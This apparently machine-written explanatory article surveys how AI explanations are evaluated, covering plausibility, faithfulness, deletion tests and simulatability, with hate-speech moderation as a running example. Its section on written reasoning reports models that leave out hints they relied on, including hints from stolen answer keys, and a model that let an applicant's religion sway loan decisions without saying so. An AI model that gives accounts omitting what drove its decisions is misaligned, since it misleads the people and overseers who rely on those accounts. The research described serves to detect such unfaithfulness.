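# Human evaluation of AI model explanations and when human intuition is the right standard

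## What model explanations are and what people can be asked about them

In artificial intelligence research, an explanation is anything meant to show a person why a model gave a particular output. It can be a set of highlighted words, a few similar cases or a written reason. The field that builds explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because most current models are neural networks with so many learned parameters that nobody can work out the reason for an output by inspecting them directly. Developers use explanations to look for errors in their models, while doctors, loan officers and content moderators use them to decide whether to follow a model's advice.

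It is hard to judge whether an explanation of a model's output is good, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with. Writing one would require already knowing how the model reached that output. Researchers therefore often ask people, who can answer several different kinds of questions about the same explanation.

Social media platforms, for example, use classifiers, models that sort posts into categories, to flag possible hate speech for human moderators to review. The classifiers cannot yet replace the moderators. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that full automation would either remove large amounts of content that is not hateful or miss a substantial share of what is. Among the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, meaning they were profane or aggressive but not aimed at a protected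 group.

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studied a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that flagged this line from the New York Times as hateful: "for many Africans, the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black." Suppose that a user posts the line and a moderator sees it flagged, with "hatred" and both occurrences of "black" highlighted.

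### Kinds of explanation

Highlighting of this sort is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores or highlights the parts of the input that contributed to the output. The obvious way to get such scores is to hide a word and see how the classifier reacts. Kennedy and colleagues used a refinement called Sampling and Occlusion. Let $s(x)$ be the amount by which the classifier's score for "hate" exceeds its score for "non-hate" on a post $x$. The method swaps the words near a phrase $p$ for others that a language model proposes, measures how far $s$ falls when it hides $p$, and averages over many swaps:

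$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\,]$$

Because the neighbouring words vary, a high score for "black" means that the word pushes the classifier towards "hate" in many contexts, not only near "hatred".

The moderator could instead see similar past cases. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) looked at comments that a classifier had wrongly labelled toxic. For each one, it retrieved the training examples labelled toxic that were closest to the comment in the model's internal representation. One comment praised Kobe as the best player ever, with a swear word for emphasis. The examples retrieved for it were full of toxic uses of the same swear word, which suggests where the mistake came from.

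A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the output: without the word "black", the classifier would have let the post through. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) treats the search for one as an optimisation problem. Writing $g$ for the model and $c$ for the cost of an edit, the counterfactual is the cheapest altered text $z$ that gets a different output:

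$$x_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_z\, c(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(z) \neq g(x)$$

This definition doesn't require the edit to make the post any less hateful. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed counterfactuals to people standing in for moderators. One of the edits removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that insulted Chinese people, and the classifier's label flipped to non-hateful even though the tweet was still arguably hateful.

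Explanations can also use named concepts. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built a hate speech classifier around a list of adjectives that social scientists had drawn up. A large language model scores how well each adjective fits the post, and a small classifier uses those scores to classify it. The moderator would see the few adjectives with the most weight. These must have affected the decision, since the scores are the small classifier's only input, but how the language model arrived at the scores remains unclear.

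Written reasons have spread with large language models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a moderation model that takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a decision and its reasoning. OpenAI says developers can read this reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. But Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues caution that a language model can produce a reasonable-sounding account that does not reflect what drove its prediction. Other written reasons concern the post more than the model. In *BiasX* (2023), for instance, crowdworkers acting as moderators read short machine-written statements of the stereotype a post implied.

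### Four questions to put to a person

The easiest question to ask people is whether an explanation looks right. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, asks annotators "Do the highlighted spans make sense from a human perspective?" on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means a close match with what a human would select. The answers measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people or how closely it matches the words they would have picked themselves. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) asks participants to rate a different question, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" This question is aimed at faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation represents what produced the output, but participants can still only report an impression.

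The highlighted newspaper sentence is likely to score badly on either scale, because a moderator will see at once that the word "black" is no reason to call a sentence hateful. But a low rating does not show what went wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that strange highlighting can come from a flawed model that the explanation describes correctly or from a sound model that it describes badly, and that people cannot confidently tell which. Sensible highlighting is not reliable evidence either, because a faulty explanation method can produce it for a faulty model.

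People can also be asked to predict what the model will do. How well they can do this after seeing explanations is called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates forward simulation, in which people guess the output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see an input with its output and explanation and then predict what the model does with an altered version. The same highlighted post may help people predict the model. A moderator who has seen the classifier pick out "black" in a harmless sentence can guess that it will also flag an announcement for Black History Month.

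Whether an explanation helps the moderator decide better is a separate question, and a researcher needs a comparison group that works without explanations to answer it. For the newspaper sentence, the explanation probably doesn't help, since a careful reader keeps the post up either way. It could even hurt, if a moderator in a hurry looks only at the three charged words and deletes the post.

Finally, a researcher can ask whether the explanation helps anyone find the model's faults. The explanation of the post that looked so wrong does best on this question. Kennedy and colleagues averaged their importance scores over a whole test set and found names of groups among the words that counted most towards "hate". To check this suspicion, they tested the classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles that mention such groups, which they assumed to contain no hate speech outside quotations. The classifier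 was right only 78% of the time. Retraining it with a penalty on the importance of group names raised that to 90%, with little loss in detecting real hate speech. The researchers found this fault by averaging over thousands of posts, and a moderator who sees one odd highlight has much less evidence of it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give three of these questions an exact form. Let $f$ be the function that assigns every input its true label and $g$ the function that the model computes. Model error is then

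$$z(x) = \mathbb{I}[f(x) \neq g(x)]$$

which equals 1 where the two disagree and 0 elsewhere. A person carries around an approximation of each function. Predicting the model tests the person's version of $g$, deciding better tests their version of $f$, and finding faults tests their version of $z$. Whether an explanation looks right has no place in the scheme, because Chen and colleagues left subjective ratings out.

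When there are only two labels and a moderator can see the model's answer, knowing whether that answer is wrong ($z$) is equivalent to knowing the correct label ($f$) for a single post. For example, a moderator who knows that a flag is wrong also knows that the post is not hateful. Finding faults becomes a separate task when it involves the pattern of errors across many posts and their causes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) accordingly tested finding bugs in training data separately from predicting the model's behavior.

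People in different roles need to know different things. According to Chen and colleagues, decision-makers such as doctors and judges need to understand $f$, while developers need to understand $z$ because they want to correct the model. Auditors need to know whether $g$ and $z$ comply with the law. The needs of people affected by a decision vary. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, whereas a rejected loan applicant may care more about how the model decides and where it errs, in order to appeal. A user whose post has disappeared is presumably in the same position as the loan applicant.

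The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose a post really does insult Black people, and the explanation highlights both the insult and the group name. The explanation looks right and the moderator rightly deletes the post, but nobody learns that the group name alone might have triggered the flag. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in which the explanation looked plausible but the decision was bad. Its BERT classifier relied on several of the same words that human annotators had marked in an antisemitic post, but it labelled the post as merely offensive when the annotators had called it hate speech.

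*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports experimental evidence of the split. In the study, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Each explanation highlighted a region of the chart, which overlapped the region that decided the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. Both results are suggestive, since they come from exploratory analyses. But participants couldn't rely on background knowledge, so the task isolates fairly well what they got from the explanations.

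### Three levels of evaluation

Besides deciding what to ask, a researcher has to decide whom to ask and about what task. The standard vocabulary for this second decision comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that evaluation in the field largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation.

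Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real experts doing the real task. In the running example, professional moderators work through posts under their platform's policy while the researcher counts wrong removals and missed hate speech. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow experts to do a shortened or partial version of the task, which makes it easier to recruit them. As a demanding baseline, they recommend using how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

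In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, guess the model's output, or say how the input would have to change to get a different output. Guessing the output is a proxy task, meaning that it stands in for the real decision. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of evaluation with 283 participants from an online panel, who each judged 12 flagged tweets. The participants were not moderators, although their task was close to a moderator's.

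In functionally-grounded evaluation, a formula scores the explanation, for example by its brevity, and no people are involved. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the general type of model, or when a method was still immature or a human experiment would be unethical. One common practice is a borderline case because people supply the standard but don't judge the explanation. Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts, and crowdworkers marked the words that justified their labels in the hateful and offensive ones. Software can now compare any model's highlights with those human rationales.

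The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed how to connect the levels to the real task as an open problem.

### How often researchers ask anyone

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the explainable AI papers that include a human study. With a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI" or placed a word like "explainable" or "interpretable" beside "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 also had "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview" in the title or abstract. The team read these 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found some form of human study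 in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that she had expected 30 or 40%.

That number depends heavily on the filter. Its list of terms lacks "study" and "participants", so the phrase "a user study with 200 participants" is not enough for an abstract to pass. The moderation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues would also have failed, because neither its title nor its abstract contains any of the required pairs. Nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers, and the calculation counts them all as having no human study. For the same reason, the data cannot support the paper's further claim that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans contain such evidence.

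Suh and colleagues concede that the search is imprecise but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The error could be larger. They cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users, nearly thirty times their own figure. That rate is probably too high for XAI as a whole, since leading conferences may well be stricter than the rest of the field. The 0.7% is best treated as a lower bound, because it counts only papers that mention a test with people in one of a few set phrases and actually contain one.

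Such tests are uncommon. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of papers stated that explanations serve users, while most had run no user study. Researchers who do ask people often ask only the easiest question. Many of the 128 studies asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review in which a large portion of the literature relied on questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), who tested an assistant that teaches chess, argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations will raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

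## How plausibility and faithfulness are defined and measured

A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, while a faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reasons. People who say that an explanation satisfies them have found it plausible, but it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should measure the two separately. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misdescribes the model, the judge makes a decision with legal consequences on false grounds.

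Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise the correct explanation would not need one. Human rationales, the words or reasons people give for the correct answer, cannot test faithfulness either, because they show what the model should have relied on, while explanations must also account for the model's mistakes.

Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would follow the model more often when it was right. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

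The definition of faithfulness leaves open what a model's reasoning process is, and when two such processes count as the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they listed without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
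- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The assumption about identical predictions is especially doubtful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs but arbitrarily manipulated highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

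### Ratings and overlap

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of plausibility, each measured differently. In the broad sense, people judge how reasonable an explanation is, for instance on the 1-to-5 scale described earlier. In the narrow sense, people mark the important words in a post without seeing the explanation, and software computes how closely the model's highlights match theirs.

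The narrow version takes less human work, since one set of human rationales can be used to score any number of explanation methods. But it only approximates the broad version, because a moderator might accept several different highlightings of the same post as sensible, while an annotator marks just one.

Suppose a user posts "These immigrants are filthy parasites ruining our lovely town". An annotator marks three words: "filthy", "parasites" and "ruining". The explanation highlights four: "immigrants", "filthy", "parasites" and "town". Call the annotator's set $H$ and the model's set $M$. Intersection over union divides the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in either set:

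$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.40$$

Token F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's highlights that the annotator also marked, here 2 out of 4, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model found, here 2 out of 3. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

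For a single pair of sets, the two measures always agree on which explanation is better, because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. They diverge in benchmarks, which often apply a threshold to intersection over union. A common rule counts a highlighted passage as a match only if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Under this rule, the example is a complete miss if we treat the annotator's three words as one rationale.

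Both measures treat every highlighted word alike, even though feature attributions usually give each word a score. The pointing game uses only the top score. It counts a hit when the highest-scoring word lies inside the human rationale, and the rate over $N$ posts is

$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[\arg\max_w a_i(w) \in H_i\big]$$

where $a_i(w)$ is the score of word $w$ in post $i$. If "parasites" scores highest, the example is a hit, and it doesn't matter that "town" is also highlighted.

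Rank correlation compares the whole order of importance, so it needs people to supply an order too. Spearman's version, for $n$ words without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$. If a person ranks four words as "parasites", "filthy", "ruining", "immigrants" and the model ranks them "filthy", "parasites", "immigrants", "ruining", every word is one place off and $\rho$ is 0.6. In a long post most words matter little to either side, and their more or less arbitrary order can dominate the result. Nauta and colleagues note published criticism of both Spearman's measure and its main alternative, Kendall's tau.

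Plausibility is a popular criterion. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. They sorted the evaluations by twelve properties, calling plausibility "coherence" and faithfulness "correctness". By Jin, Li and Hamarneh's count, 181 of the papers contained a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of those (38%) measured plausibility, more than any other property. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often plausibility, so many new methods were published without any quantitative test of faithfulness.

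Even more papers relied on plausibility informally. A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. The review ends in 2020, before written explanations from large language models became common, so it provides little information about how researchers evaluate those.

### Where human rationales come from

The narrow sense of plausibility depends on the quality of the human rationales. The best-known collection is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which puts seven existing datasets into a common format. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, answering yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, checking claims against sources, and inferring from reports of medical trials whether a treatment had an effect. For each item, people had marked the passages that supported the right answer.

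Most of these annotators had marked enough text to justify the answer, but not all the text that could justify it, so a model loses points if it highlights different but equally good evidence. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive annotations on parts of several test sets, using medical doctors for the trial reports. The instructions also affect what annotators mark. In e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the sentences contradicted each other, but were allowed to mark words only in the second if the sentences were neutral.

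DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 for the Wikipedia questions to 0.85 for claim checking, though the 0.85 is based on just 24 documents. On the Wikipedia questions, individual annotators had an average token F1 of 0.62 against the majority vote. Since each annotator's marks also counted towards that majority, agreement between two independent people would probably be lower. A model that scored 0.62 on such data would match the majority vote about as well as the average annotator did.

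Hate speech is harder to agree on. Mathew and colleagues drew the HateXplain posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and ran a pilot with 621 crowdworkers to select 253 annotators. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three people supplied rationales. These people had not always labelled the post themselves, so some may have had to justify a label they would not have chosen.

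The annotators marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post had 23.4 words. Agreement between them was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Mathew and colleagues point out that this is much higher than in other hate speech datasets. Still, all three annotators chose different labels for 919 of the 20,148 posts, and the team dropped those posts from its analysis.

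Some of the remaining labels look wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a new classifier on 1,922 HateXplain posts, and the classifier disagreed with the official label on 597 of them. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and judged the label problematic in 335 cases. Some posts labelled normal, for example, contained derogatory language about a group. The 335 cases make up 17% of the test sample, and the full share could be higher because the reviewers did not check posts where the classifier and the label agreed. A mislabelled post has a rationale that supports the wrong label, or no rationale if it was wrongly labelled normal.

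Comparing explanations with human rationales can also fail to reveal a biased classifier. Annotators sometimes mark the name of the targeted group along with the insult. "White", for example, was one of the three most frequent content words in the rationales for offensive posts. An explanation that highlights a group name can therefore match the human rationale even if the classifier would flag that name in any sentence.

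### Deleting the highlighted words

To test faithfulness, researchers usually leave people out and experiment on the model. If the highlighted words really produced the output, deleting them should change it. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for a post $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

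$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the highlighted words remain, and should be low. Suppose a classifier gives the post about immigrants a 90% probability of being hateful. If the probability drops to 35% without the four highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it drops to 80% with only those four words, sufficiency is 0.10. These scores mean the highlights capture most, but not all, of what the classifier used.

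When an explanation gives every word a score, evaluators have to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average number that people mark, which makes the test depend partly on how much people highlight. To compare scoring methods, they instead averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

That comparison is good evidence that the more plausible of two methods can be the less faithful one. One method used the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when the model combines the words. The other, LIME, ran the model on many altered versions of the text and fitted a simple model to the results. Attention matched the human rationales better on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all seven. A team that chose the method closer to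 the human rationales would usually have picked the less faithful one.

The comparison also shows why overlap scores need a baseline. On a set of commonsense questions, attention scored 0.606 on a measure of how well it ranked the marked words above the others, only slightly above the 0.594 that random scores reached.

Training on human rationales can widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Mathew and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to direct its attention to the words that annotators had marked. Token F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.51, but comprehensiveness barely moved, from 0.278 to 0.281, and sufficiency got slightly worse. The highlights matched the annotators' much more closely but were no more faithful on these measures. The effect depends on the model, since the same training lowered token F1 for BERT.

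A post with words deleted may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may change its output for that reason alone. Nauta and colleagues describe several attempts to fix this, including filling the gaps with realistic substitutes and retraining the model on texts with the words removed, though retraining tests the new model instead of the original. Deletion can also mislead when parts of the input don't contribute independently. If a post contains two insults and either would be enough for a flag, deleting one changes nothing, so an accurate highlight on it looks unfaithful.

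Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a rule into the training data, so that they know the right explanation in advance. Nauta and colleagues cite a study that generated pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in the colour of one part, then checked whether the explanations pointed to that part. Researchers still have to confirm that the model learned the rule, usually by showing that its accuracy is almost perfect. It is uncertain how far the results carry over to models trained on real posts.

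Disagreements between explanation methods are hard to settle without a planted answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied two common methods to a toxicity classifier they had trained on 20,000 comments from news sites. Shapley Additive Explanations, or SHAP, divides the output among the words using a game-theory method for dividing winnings among players. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to the full text. SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread it across the sentence. A moderator who saw the SHAP results would think the classifier works like a keyword filter, but one who saw the Integrated Gradients results would think it reads context. Dhara and Sheth compared selected cases by eye and ran no deletion tests, so their study doesn't show which impression is closer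 to the truth.

### Randomising the model

A cruder check is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this check to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels relevant to an image classifier's output. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and produced a new map at each stage. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should degrade as more of the weights are randomized.

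Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Their simpler relatives, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Integrated Gradients fell in between. In its maps of a bird photograph, the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer matched the original.

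Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model. People expect an explanation of the label "bird" to show the bird's outline, so looking at the maps would not have exposed the problem.

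*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the check depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a random network. By contrast, in a photograph of a single bird, the method may have little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights, which the check tests, necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a map can change with the weights and still describe them wrongly.

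### How the two properties combine

Because an explanation can have either property without the other, there are four combinations. Here the post about immigrants and the newspaper sentence from the previous section supply the cases:

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The classifier reacts to "filthy parasites", and the explanation highlights those words. | The classifier reacts to "immigrants", but the explanation highlights "filthy parasites". |
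| **Not plausible** | The classifier flags the newspaper sentence because of "black", and the explanation highlights "black". | The classifier reacts to "immigrants", but the explanation highlights "our" and "town". |

Overlap with a human rationale distinguishes the rows of this table (plausible or implausible) but not the columns (faithful or unfaithful). In both plausible cases, the moderator sees the same highlights on the same post and cannot tell whether the classifier's score depends on the identity word. A deletion test would show this. If the score does depend on that word, it would drop sharply without "immigrants" but hardly fall without "filthy parasites".

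Nauta and colleagues cite a well-known image classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow scores badly on plausibility when compared with an outline of the animal, but it is faithful because it correctly shows what the classifier relied on.

Written explanations can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate component, trained on examples people wrote, writes the explanation. This training rewards text that sounds like a human reason but doesn't tie that text to the model's decision.

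### Testing written reasoning

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to avoid this problem because the reasoning comes first and could have produced the answer. One way to check whether it did is to alter the reasoning and see if the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

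Most recent tests instead add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

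Text hints changed the answer in this way 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the models' parameter counts explained almost none of the variation. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but the supposed earlier conversation in only 35.5%.

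These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Young reports that in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used the same kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, and he attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the position and form of a cue also affect the rates.

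The measured rate also depends on the judge. Young's alternative procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor's view, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one procedure and seventh under the other. The figures are therefore better evidence that omissions are common than of how often a particular model makes them.

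The final answer shown to users may be less informative than the full reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A more innocent explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a moderator who sees only the final answer misses the decisive factor.

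There is some dispute over whether leaving out the hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) cites a paper whose title includes the claim that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). Reasoning that omits the hint may contain only steps that the model used, which would make it correct but incomplete. However, someone who wants to know why the model gave a wrong answer needs to know about the hint.

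Reasoning models seem more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than non-reasoning models do, across several types of cue. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too, without planted hints.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched automatically for factors that influence a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed versions of a loan application that differed in the applicant's religion, and religion influenced its decision. The model never cited religion in its reasoning. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both versions, but treated it as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness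 in the other. A loan officer who read only one of the two explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

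## Whether explanations let people predict the model

A loan officer who trusted the explanation about debt and income would wrongly expect the model to treat an applicant of a different religion the same way. Simulatability tests check for such errors by measuring how well people can predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's output for an input, then predict its output for an edited version. A counterfactual test catches mistakes like the loan officer's, which are about what happens when one detail changes.

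Neither score means much by itself, since people can often predict a model without any explanation. A moderator who assumes that a classifier will flag whatever looks hateful will usually be right. Researchers therefore also need predictions from people who see no explanations, either in a separate control group or from the same people at an earlier stage. They report the difference:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

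A forward test in which participants serve as their own control runs as follows:

1. Participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs.
2. They predict the outputs for new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from step 2 a second time, still without explanations of those inputs.

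A counterfactual test needs no study phase. Participants see the original inputs and the model's outputs, and predict its outputs for edited versions of those inputs. They then repeat the task with explanations of the original outputs.

### Explanations that give the answer away

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal for forward simulation, people received an input with its explanation and predicted the model's output. Many explanations make this trivial, and one that only stated the label would get a perfect score. If the reason shown beside a post is that it compares immigrants to parasites, a moderator who knows nothing else about the classifier can tell that it flagged the post. A LIME explanation can even come with an estimate of the model's output.

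In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to prevent this leak, which they had found in three earlier studies. Their forward test follows the four steps above, so participants never see an explanation for an input whose output they have to predict. In their counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original input and doesn't state the model's answer for the edited one.

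Hase and Bansal closed two other loopholes. Someone who ignores the model and gives the correct label will predict an accurate model fairly well. One of their models, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, was right 81% of the time, so this strategy would have scored 81%. They picked test items on which the model was right half the time, which cuts the score to 50%. They also made participants predict every item, because an explanation that covers only a few easy cases looks excellent if people can skip the rest.

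The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. Some worked with film reviews and others with census records, from which the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanations, they correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records.

Explanations clearly helped in only two cases. LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model on census records by 11 points, and showing a similar example from the training data raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. On film reviews, none of the five methods made a clear difference, with changes between −1.9 and +3.8 points. Either of the two positive results could be a false positive, because the analysis included 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one would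 look significant by chance. The margins of error were also around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor, a method that searches for words that nearly guarantee the output, had identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive rating. But the edit removed that word, and Anchor doesn't show what happens without it. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions for this item were right.

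Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

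### Lowering a classifier's confidence

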